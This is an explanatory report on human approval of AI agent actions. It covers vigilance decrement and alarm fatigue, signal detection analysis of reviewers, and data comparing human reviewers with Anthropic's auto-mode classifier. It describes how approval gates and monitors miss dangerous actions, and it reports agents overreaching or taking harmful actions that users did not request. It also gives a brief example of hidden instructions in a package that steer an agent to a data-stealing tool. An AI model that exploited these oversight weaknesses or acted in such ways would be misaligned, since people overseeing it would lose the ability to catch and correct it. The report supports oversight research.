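# Vigilance decrement, alarm fatigue and the cost of human review of AI actions

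## What human review of AI actions costs and how reviewers fail

An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that can edit files, run commands, send messages and spend money. Many agents stop before some of these actions and wait for a person to allow or refuse them. This stopping point is called an approval gate, and each action the person reviews is an approval request. A gate protects people only if the reviewer notices the dangerous request among the harmless ones. Psychologists and hospital researchers have studied this kind of detection for decades, and two of their findings are relevant here. In the vigilance decrement, people become worse at detecting rare targets the longer they keep watch. In alarm fatigue, people who have been exposed to many alarms that need no action respond to alarms more slowly or not at all. If either affects the people who approve AI actions, they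 will spend time reviewing requests and still let through actions that they would have stopped when fresh.

Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The share had reached 97% by the time of Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports dozens or hundreds of security decisions per developer per day. Anthropic then made an automated check the default on its individual and team plans, though users can still choose to approve actions by hand.

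### What minutes and wages leave out

A simple estimate of the cost of human review multiplies the time it takes by the reviewer's pay. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 34 people to allow or deny each of 18 actions in an AI assistant's simulated day. They took 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per request. At EUR 32 an hour, the labour rate in the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which was prepared for the European Union's AI Act, one request costs about 7 cents. A hundred requests take 13 minutes and cost EUR 7, and five hundred take 66 minutes and cost EUR 35.

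The EU study estimated the cost of human oversight for one AI product at EUR 7,764, made up of a tenth of a data scientist's time (EUR 6,400 a year), software (EUR 500) and 1,620 minutes of administrative work (EUR 864). The study warns that this estimate rests on many assumptions. It also excludes the cost of errors the overseer misses, which is reasonable for a compliance budget but means the total isn't the full cost of oversight.

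Calculating the cost of review by multiplying minutes by wages assumes that the reviewer reads the five-hundredth request as well as the first. Worse, it makes the most careless reviewer look cheapest, because clicking "approve" after one second lowers the cost of a request from 7 cents to under 1 cent.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) compares two automated guards, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The busier guard may be no safer, though most people would say it is, because a reviewer who is clicking by habit by the three-hundredth routine approval will also approve the malicious action that follows. Turan's results come from a simulation that assumes reviewers tire, so they show what fatigue would do but don't measure how much real reviewers tire.

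Software practitioners' own reports suggest that many don't review AI permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 practitioners about these requests. Just under half (47.7%) said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained of having to click something every 10 seconds, which "kind of defeats the point of being faster". People seldom overstate their own carelessness, so the true figures are probably worse.

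Others stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. Some of these users had accepted the risk because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

### Four outcomes of a review

A reviewer who faces a dangerous action can refuse it, which is a catch, or allow it, which is a miss. With a harmless action, allowing it is a correct approval and refusing it is a false rejection. The catch rate is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer stops. Yan's scripted day contained 11 actions that the user's task required and 7 that went beyond it ("overreach"), so the 34 reviewers made 612 decisions in all:

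| | Reviewer refused | Reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Overreach (238) | 142 catches | 96 misses |
| Required by the task (374) | 22 false rejections | 352 correct approvals |

The catch rate was 60% and the false rejection rate was 6%. But overreach includes actions that aren't dangerous, such as phoning the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 reviewers let the assistant do. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

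The four outcomes have very different consequences. A miss can lead to a deleted database, a false rejection means some work is delayed or repeated, and a correct approval takes 8 seconds. An estimate in minutes and wages covers only the time that all four take.

A high approval rate doesn't show how well people review, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are truly dangerous. If 1 action in 200 is dangerous, a reviewer who never erred would approve 99.5% of requests, so Anthropic's 97% approval rate could come from careful reading or from none. Anthropic grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it also reports that users reject 39% of whole plans that Claude presents for approval. That suggests people do push back when they engage with what they are reviewing. But the comparison is suggestive at best, because people can reject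 a plan for being poor even if it isn't dangerous. Judging whether a gate works requires both its catch rate and its false rejection rate.

### Discrimination and the decision criterion

The two rates tend to move together, since a more suspicious reviewer refuses more actions, both good and bad. Signal detection theory, a framework from the 1950s, measures a reviewer's suspicion separately from their skill. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI, and *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) to language models that check another model's recommendations.

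Suppose a reviewer's impression of how dangerous each request looks can be placed on a numerical scale. Impressions of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Impressions of dangerous requests follow a bell curve of the same width, centred on a higher value. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. It measures how well the reviewer can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, regardless of how readily they object. The reviewer refuses every request that looks more dangerous than a certain threshold. This threshold, called the decision criterion, is how much evidence of danger the reviewer needs before objecting.

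A reviewer with a d′ of 2 and a threshold at 1.0 catches 84% of dangerous actions, because the threshold lies one standard deviation below the centre of the dangerous curve and 84% of a bell curve lies above that point. The threshold also lies one standard deviation above the centre of the harmless curve, so the reviewer wrongly rejects 16% of harmless actions. The table compares this reviewer with three others who have got worse in different ways. Its last two columns assume 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous.

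| Reviewer | d′ | Threshold | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Misses | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 0.8 | 158 |
| Slower to object | 2.0 | 1.5 | 69% | 7% | 1.5 | 66 |
| Worse at telling cases apart | 1.5 | 1.0 | 69% | 16% | 1.5 | 158 |
| Approves 18% of requests unread | 2.0 | 1.0 | 69% | 13% | 1.5 | 130 |

The catch rate falls from 84% to 69% in all three cases, but the consequences differ. Per 1,000 actions, the reviewer who has become less willing to object misses about 0.75 more dangerous ones and wrongly rejects about 90 fewer harmless ones. That is worse overall only if a miss does more than roughly 120 times as much harm as a false rejection. Turan weights the worst kind of miss at 50 times a needless escalation, and says that the ratio is a chosen value. The reviewer whose d′ has dropped misses just as many dangerous actions,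 with no reduction in false rejections.

The remedies also differ. An employer can try to shift a reviewer's criterion by changing what the reviewer expects to see or how serious errors seem. Poor discrimination may result from missing information rather than the reviewer's attitude. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. If the screen shows only the script's name, being more suspicious doesn't help the reviewer tell a good script from a bad one.

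The table's last reviewer is an awkward case for the theory. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of experiments, points out that people's attention may lapse for a while during a long watch. Their catches and false alarms then both fall, which is hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with weaker discrimination. An analyst who saw only the 69% and the 13% would infer a d′ of about 1.6 and a threshold of about 1.1, although neither had changed on the requests the reviewer read. This matters more at an approval gate than in a radar room, because a person who has stopped reading can still press "approve".

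To recover the two quantities from observed rates, Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use the standard formulas

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)],

where H is the catch rate, F is the false rejection rate, and Z converts a rate into standard deviations. The criterion c counts from the midpoint between the two curves, so c is 0 for the fresh reviewer and 0.5 for the one who is slower to object. It comes out at 0.25 for the reviewer with the lower d′, whose threshold never moved, because the midpoint did. Anyone comparing studies needs to check which scale they use. Applied to Yan's pooled results, the formulas give a d′ of about 1.8 and a c of about 0.7.

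Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme, some with no help and others with various kinds of AI assistance. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in d′, which measures how well people distinguish sets with the theme from sets without it. But people who received a recommendation from the AI needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, a shift that an accuracy score alone can miss. Knowing more about the task improved people's discrimination but did not change how much evidence they needed. The tasks were word puzzles and each person did 20 of them, so the size of the shift may not carry over to approval gates. The possibility of such a shift is still reason enough to record both false alarms and misses.

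### Why most flags can be false

Reviewers often see only some of an agent's actions, because an automated detector scores each one and the system pauses those that look risky. The detector's predictive value, the share of its flags that point to something needing intervention, can be surprisingly low.

Suppose again that 1 action in 200 is dangerous, and that the detector flags 90% of dangerous actions and 10% of harmless ones. Out of 2,000 actions, 10 are dangerous and the detector flags 9 of them. It also flags 199 of the 1,990 harmless ones. The reviewer receives 208 requests, of which 9 are real, or about 4%. In general, with base rate p, the predictive value is

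pH / [pH + (1 − p)F],

where H and F are now the detector's rates of flagging dangerous and harmless actions. This is Bayes' law. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses it to work out how an ideal operator would respond to a detector of known accuracy. Such an operator keeps two criteria, one for cases that the detector has flagged and one for cases that it has passed.

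A detector has its own threshold, and raising it reduces false flags but increases misses. In Anthropic's published figures for a two-stage classifier, the fast first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the false flags to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic gives no base rate, but if 1 in 200 actions were dangerous, the share of flags that were correct (the predictive value) would rise from about 5% to about 51%. About one more dangerous action in every 2,000 actions would also go unreviewed. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the exact size of this tradeoff is uncertain.

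### Four things that "more volume" can mean

People who worry that higher volume makes reviewers less accurate may mean any of four changes, and each may reduce accuracy for a different reason.

One possible cause of reviewer failure is longer time on watch. Reviewing sixty requests over four hours means a longer watch than reviewing them in one hour, though the amount of reading is the same. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on military and industrial monitoring, attributes the decline in vigilance to simply having to look for an infrequent signal over a continuous period. If this is why a reviewer fails, breaks and shorter shifts are the natural remedy, and removing half the requests might do little.

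Or the number of requests may rise, say from 60 an hour to 120. The same chapter reports that people detect a smaller share of targets when events come faster, even if the chance that any one event is a target stays the same. The pace may also change how people fail. According to *The vigilance decrement*, early investigators found that most misses at slow rates came from a stricter criterion for reporting a target, while people's ability to tell targets from other events declined more as events came faster. Later work has challenged the second finding. If pace is the problem, each reviewer needs fewer requests per hour, which requires more reviewers or a gate that sends fewer actions to review.

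Dangerous requests can also become rarer because the agent improves, even if the total number of requests stays the same. Reviewers who come to expect no danger may demand more evidence before they object. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that the cost of verifying highly accurate output can therefore rise, and cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant goes up as the AI gets better. Rest doesn't change the reviewers' expectation, because it is correct. An employer could reward catches, or place known dangerous cases, made harmless, among the real ones. *Flow-by-Flow* also points out that harmful approvals can increase even as the error rate falls. If applications to a review agency triple while the error rate halves, harmful approvals rise by half.

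Finally, the gate may start to stop more actions that need no intervention. The agent is as dangerous as before, but the reviewer gets more false alarms. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, report that after a false alarm, operators in industrial plants first assume that the next one is false too, and their distrust grows with each repetition. The fault lies in the detector or the permission rules and has to be fixed there, because telling reviewers to concentrate does not reduce the number of false alarms.

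The share of requests that involve real danger falls both when dangerous actions become rarer and when the gate sends more needless requests. A reviewer may not be able to tell which has happened, but the person who runs the gate can, by checking whether the agent or the gate changed. The effects of time and number of requests are harder to separate, because the fiftieth request of a session also comes later than the first. Anthropic found that paid testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Either the time spent reviewing or the number of prompts could have caused the drop.

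## What people catch when they approve AI actions

The fall from 17% to 5% comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode, its automated check, would become the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

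Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved and let through 6 that a tester had refused. Testers and the classifier both stopped 137 commands, and neither stopped the remaining 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
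| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Together, the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 of the more than a thousand commands (89.6%), six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. A more attentive reviewer might catch more, but these results give little support to the idea that a person will catch whatever the classifier misses.

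With this many testers, the 95% confidence interval around 13.6% is fairly narrow, from about 12% to 16%. It is less clear how well the figure applies to other people. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a directory were deleted, and they may have wanted to finish quickly. Both would make them more careless than a developer guarding a real codebase. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the command was obviously dangerous, which should have made it easier to catch than many real dangers. Their occupation is also a little uncertain. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but its chart caption, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, calls them developers. The difference matters because someone who seldom uses a command line might not recognise a destructive command.

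Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't tell from the 13.6% whether they were bad at telling harmful commands from harmless ones or just very unwilling to object. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless prompts, as Claude Code's users do. The formulas for d′ and c then give about 0.8 and 1.5, compared with 1.8 and 0.7 for the people in Yan's simulated day. On that assumption, the testers were worse at telling commands apart and less willing to object. But the formulas also assume that people read what they are judging, and the testers may not have.

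### Did the testers get worse, or did the group change?

Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late catch rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the command's position or how many testers saw it late. If it chose the position at random before the session and every tester reached it, the early and late groups would be alike on average, and the drop would likely be caused by the session. If the position depended on elapsed time, people who click quickly would be overrepresented among those who had already answered fifty prompts.

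Suppose careful testers catch 25% of dangerous commands throughout a session and fast clickers catch 2%. If careful testers make up 65% of those who see a dangerous command early and 13% of those who see one late, the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% even though no tester gets worse. The mix of testers would have to change about that much to explain the whole drop, which would be surprising.

Sorting could still explain part of the drop, so the size of any real decline is unknown. Placing the test at a random position would not fully settle the question, because testers with short sessions never reach a fiftieth prompt. Several seeded tests per person would be more informative. The classifier's block rate stayed flat however long the session had run, which counts against another explanation, that later commands were harder to recognise.

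Anthropic was also comparing its own product with the manual review it was about to replace. It cites outside tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, but those firms attacked the classifier and did not test human reviewers. Willison accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode beats constant prompting, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past it. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files before running the tests, using a tool that steals data. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) had already stress-tested auto mode in April, and Yan summarises its finding as some missed escalations when prompts were deliberately ambiguous. Neither Willison's criticism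 nor this stress test measures the human catch rate.

### People who are looking for danger

People catch many more threats when they expect danger. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. Over 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player missed a third of the threats. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the machine. By comparison, Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous.

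The players chose to play, and the two sets of commands differ, so the gap isn't a clean measurement. But it is very wide, most likely because the players were looking for threats. About 34% of the commands they saw were threats, and they knew the game was testing whether they could catch them. If so, the testers missed threats mostly because they weren't looking for them, and training them to recognise dangerous commands would do little good. Looking for threats also led some players to block many safe commands. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Even in a game about refusing commands, 7% of players approved everything.

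Yan's experiment suggests that a gate that filters out harmless requests won't automatically make people stricter with the rest. The 34 people who caught 60% of overreach had to judge all 18 actions. Another 44 people judged only 10, which a model had picked out and which included all seven cases of overreach. Although 70% of their requests deserved refusal, compared with 39% in the first group, they blocked slightly less of the overreach, 54%. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about long sessions.

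Another 35 people set one rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: always allow, ask me, or never. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions they were asked about. That is 67%, compared with 40% in the group that judged every action. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the rules determined which actions people were asked about. The rule-setters still reported feeling about as much in control as everyone else.

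### What approval rates can show

Anthropic reads the 97% approval rate in Claude Code as a sign that many users are clicking by reflex. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send actions that would leave its sandbox, a restricted working area, to an automated reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this reviewer approves around 99% of them. In the paper's illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 720 needed review and 713 passed. The reviewer approves this many even though software doesn't get bored, so a person who approves 97% may also be reading every request.

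Users' efforts to avoid the prompts are stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any shell command and another 43% whose rules cover programs such as Python, which can run almost anything. It also found that 62% of users have turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. The 97% therefore covers only the requests that still reach a person. If the rules mostly exempt routine commands, the remaining requests should be riskier than average, which makes the 97% more concerning.

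In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, from reading secret files to running destructive commands. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. An employer can therefore learn little about how someone handles approval requests from how carefully they review code.

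Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The association remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier use could have led them both to hear of more problems and to approve more. These are self-reports from a volunteer sample, and they don't show whether any of the actions approved without close review were dangerous.

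### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 means damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. At 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

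These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of each kind the pipeline flagged. If it flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 automatic ones, about 6 manual sessions and 7 automatic ones would contain serious harm, making auto mode slightly worse.

Users also chose their mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, describes a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will carry more risk of damaging a live database, however well people review the calls. There could also be a bias in the other direction, since auto mode lets an agent work for longer stretches, which gives it more time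 to do harm. The comparison is useful because the harm was real, but it can't show that switching a given session to auto mode would have made it safer.

### Reviewing an agent's finished work

Several other experiments had people review code or other work that an agent had already produced. This differs from approving a command, as Wu and colleagues' survey shows, but it lets researchers watch what reviewers do when they miss something.

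Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three. A coding agent wrote the required function, and the participant could read it, edit it, run it or question the agent before handing it over. In each round, one of the agent's solutions was correct, one visibly failed the automatic checks, with a comment that exposed the problem, and one had a silent defect that passed the checks. The instructions had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

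Participants readily spotted the visible failures, unsurprisingly, since they couldn't hand over the work until the checks passed. They found and fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. The rate also rose with programming skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

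Participants' confidence barely predicted whether they succeeded. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), the participant rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 that the solution met every requirement. Time spent was a better predictor, as participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants failed, they had done more than the compulsory checks, so someone watching only for activity would have judged those reviews adequate. Often, though, the extra checks could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code totalled a member's charges but failed to subtract refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have shown a balance other than zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, and in five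 of those they didn't see what it meant.

Performance improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, the opposite of what Anthropic found. But participants saw their first-round results between rounds, and one said that an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap. Suspicion was also justified, because four of the six tasks contained a fault. Real reviewers seldom learn what they missed, and Anthropic's testers met only one planted danger.

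A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. If it holds up, the effect wears off after a single good result, which is discouraging for approval gates where hundreds of good results separate the bad ones.

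Other work finds similar overconfidence. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, which are statements of what a program should do that a computer can check. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Counting a rejected incorrect assertion as a catch gives a d′ of only about 0.6. Plain-language explanations did not help overall. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy.

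The best evidence on how individual reviewers change over time is observational. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of reviewers' experience, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

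Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, but they didn't measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the period. Better agents would also produce the pattern they found, with more approvals, fewer comments and no change for human authors. They reply that approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, but the two are hard to separate because they increase together for every reviewer. Neither their study nor Anthropic's experiment can show that a given reviewer's catch rate fell, because Yu and colleagues tracked individuals without knowing which changes were bad, and Anthropic's experiment had a known danger but tested each person only once.

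Reviewers also can't catch every danger from the prompt alone. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) pairs dangerous tasks with harmless versions. The agent proposes the same command in both, and only a tool in the workspace differs. Automated approvers that relied on the text blocked both. A person who sees only the command has the same problem, as with the request to run setup.py. Anthropic's test used commands whose danger was plain from the text, so it measured attention under favourable conditions.

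### Replacing the reviewer or supporting the reviewer

Anthropic argues for automated checks because users approve nearly everything, write broad exemptions or turn the prompts off. A classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands and isn't subject to fatigue is an improvement on that, and it spares people the interruptions, though carefully reading every prompt may be safer in principle. Trębacz and colleagues make the same argument for Codex, saying that friction harms security because frustrated users switch to a mode with no enforced limits.

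Anthropic still leaves some decisions to people. Auto mode returns to manual prompts after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the company recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Some customers set their own limits. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

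Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is how developers build agents. Users have to pursue their own goals while also judging the safety of each step, using information that arrives faster than anyone can read it. Over time, they argue, relying on the agent also weakens the skills needed to judge it, so that "oversight degrades the overseer". Developers may make this worse by training on approvals. Tired people approve confidently worded plans that are easy to skim, and a system trained on those approvals will produce more of them.

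One proposed remedy is to take the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's capabilities. Developers could have users record their own view before seeing the agent's, or group related actions so users can judge them together. Employers could give reviewers breaks, rotate them, plant errors for them to catch, and have them practice regularly without AI.

They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns documents to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent asks people to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but say that no interface can fix exhaustion or a lack of expertise. They reject the argument that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, because training on human preferences can't be trusted to produce such agents when the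 humans are tired and prefer agreeable answers.

The evidence is stronger for the problem they describe than for the remedies they propose. Much of the research they cite on declining skills concerns other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and they list remedies without testing them on people who approve agents' actions. The results on new displays and user-written rules show that a sensible redesign can fail to improve accuracy. They also acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

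The two positions partly overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues also want automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement. They differ over what happens to the people who still review actions. Anthropic's advice relies on users to notice when the stakes are high and then to review well, perhaps after weeks in which the classifier decided nearly everything. The Gusto engineer seems to manage this. But among the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, the 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the others did.

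## How detection changes with time on watch and with rare targets

Psychologists have run vigilance experiments since the Second World War. These experiments test each person on many known targets over an hour or two, whereas Anthropic's test gave each person one dangerous command.

The research began with British radar operators who, on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, watched their screens for the brief blips that marked German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection* recounts that they missed more blips as the watch went on, even though they were well trained and had every reason to care. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why.

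### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth replaced the radar screen with a simpler display, a 6-inch pointer that moved around a blank white face one step every second and occasionally skipped a step. The observer had to report each skip. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* gives 12 skips in 20 minutes, and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, so between 0.7% and 1% of the pointer's movements were skips.

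Observers' detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half-hour of a two-hour watch, then more slowly for the rest of it. *The vigilance decrement* reproduces three similar curves from other laboratories, all for tasks with about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one and from around 70% to just over 50% in the other two. A 1974 review cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection* found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes and that at least half of it happens in the first 15. At 8 seconds per request, as in Yan's experiment, a reviewer working without a break would handle about 225 requests in half an hour.

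Mackworth also tried several ways to prevent the decline. Observers who worked two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them recovered fully. Telling observers how well they were doing reduced or removed the decline. Another group watched the clock while waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and urged them to try harder. Waiting for the call made them worse overall, but they improved sharply once it came.

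The telephone call may have helped mainly by interrupting the task rather than by encouraging people, and *The vigilance decrement* classes it as an interruption. Mackworth told another group that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour, and that they should be on high alert and expect more signals then, but this had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both the missed targets and the slowing of people's reactions. A short pause may therefore help a reviewer more than a reminder to be careful.

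### What gets worse during a watch

The catch rate can fall because observers adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a target or because they become worse at telling targets from non-targets. Psychologists have argued since 1963 about which explains the vigilance decrement.

Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory thought detections declined because observers adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. Colleagues had noticed that false alarms fell along with detections, as they would if observers required more evidence before responding. In Broadbent and Gregory's own experiments with lights and sounds, the criterion became stricter over time while sensitivity (d′) did not change. Oddly, their observers' detection rate didn't fall either, so the experiments did not reproduce the decline they were meant to explain.

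In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor reached the opposite conclusion. They used a clock hand that moved smoothly and sometimes paused, and found that d′ fell as the watch went on. It fell even in a forced-choice version, in which observers have to pick one of the options and so can't hold back from reporting a signal. Both results held up in further experiments. Broadbent and Gregory found no fall in d′ in 1965 with flashes every 3.5 seconds, while Jane Mackworth found one only when the flashes came quickly.

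Parasuraman (1979) proposed that the task determines whether observers become less able to tell targets from non-targets (a fall in d′) during a watch. Suppose an observer watches two lights. If the target is one light being dimmer than the other, the task is called simultaneous, because everything needed for the judgement is in view. If the target is both lights being slightly dimmer than usual, the task is called successive, because the observer has to compare them with a remembered standard. After sorting earlier studies this way, Parasuraman concluded that d′ falls only when a successive task is combined with a fast stream of events, though even then it doesn't always fall.

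Parasuraman's own experiments fit this pattern. In one, people listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. The target was either a tone hidden in noise (a simultaneous task) or a tone slightly louder than the others (a successive task). Detections and false alarms both declined in all four conditions, but d′ fell only for the louder tone at the faster rate. The psychologist John Swets put the threshold for this drop in d′ at one event every 2.5 seconds or less. Few people who read approval requests get through them that quickly, so if Parasuraman is right, the main risk of a long session for a careful reviewer is a stricter criterion.

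See and colleagues (1995) concluded that people lose discrimination in many more situations than Parasuraman had thought. They combined 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions, and measured how far discrimination fell between the first and last parts of each watch. They divided each fall by a measure of the unexplained variation in people's scores so that they could compare different tasks. Discrimination got worse in the great majority of conditions, and the mean fall on this scale was 0.73. The median was only 0.55, because a few extreme results, including one near 5, raised the mean.

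In the same analysis, the effect of pace also depended on whether people judged a physical feature, such as brightness, or a symbol, such as a digit. For successive judgements, which compare each item with a standard held in memory, the predicted loss for physical features rose from almost nothing at slow rates to about 1.0 at the fastest, while the loss for symbols fell slightly as the pace increased. Approving a command is probably a successive judgement of symbols, since the reviewer compares text with a remembered instruction. If so, slowing the requests down would do little to protect discrimination, though no condition in the analysis closely resembled reading code.

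Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) objected that much of this apparent loss could be an artefact of having very few false alarms. Suppose an observer's d′ stays at 4 throughout a watch, and only the threshold rises, from 2.7 to 3.3. The catch rate falls from 90% to 76%. The false alarm rate also falls, from 0.35% to 0.05%, but in a block of 100 harmless events the researcher will usually see no false alarms at either threshold. The researcher therefore measures no change in the false alarm rate and calculates that d′ has fallen by 0.6, when it has not changed. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, raise the same problem and recommend tasks that produce more false alarms.

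To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues had people watch a stream of words and respond to any four-legged animal. The other words all named everyday objects for one group, but for another they included some animals without four legs, which people sometimes mistook for targets. When the researchers calculated d′ from all the words, it seemed to fall in both groups. When they used only the targets and the easily confused animals, d′ did not fall, but the criterion still became stricter.

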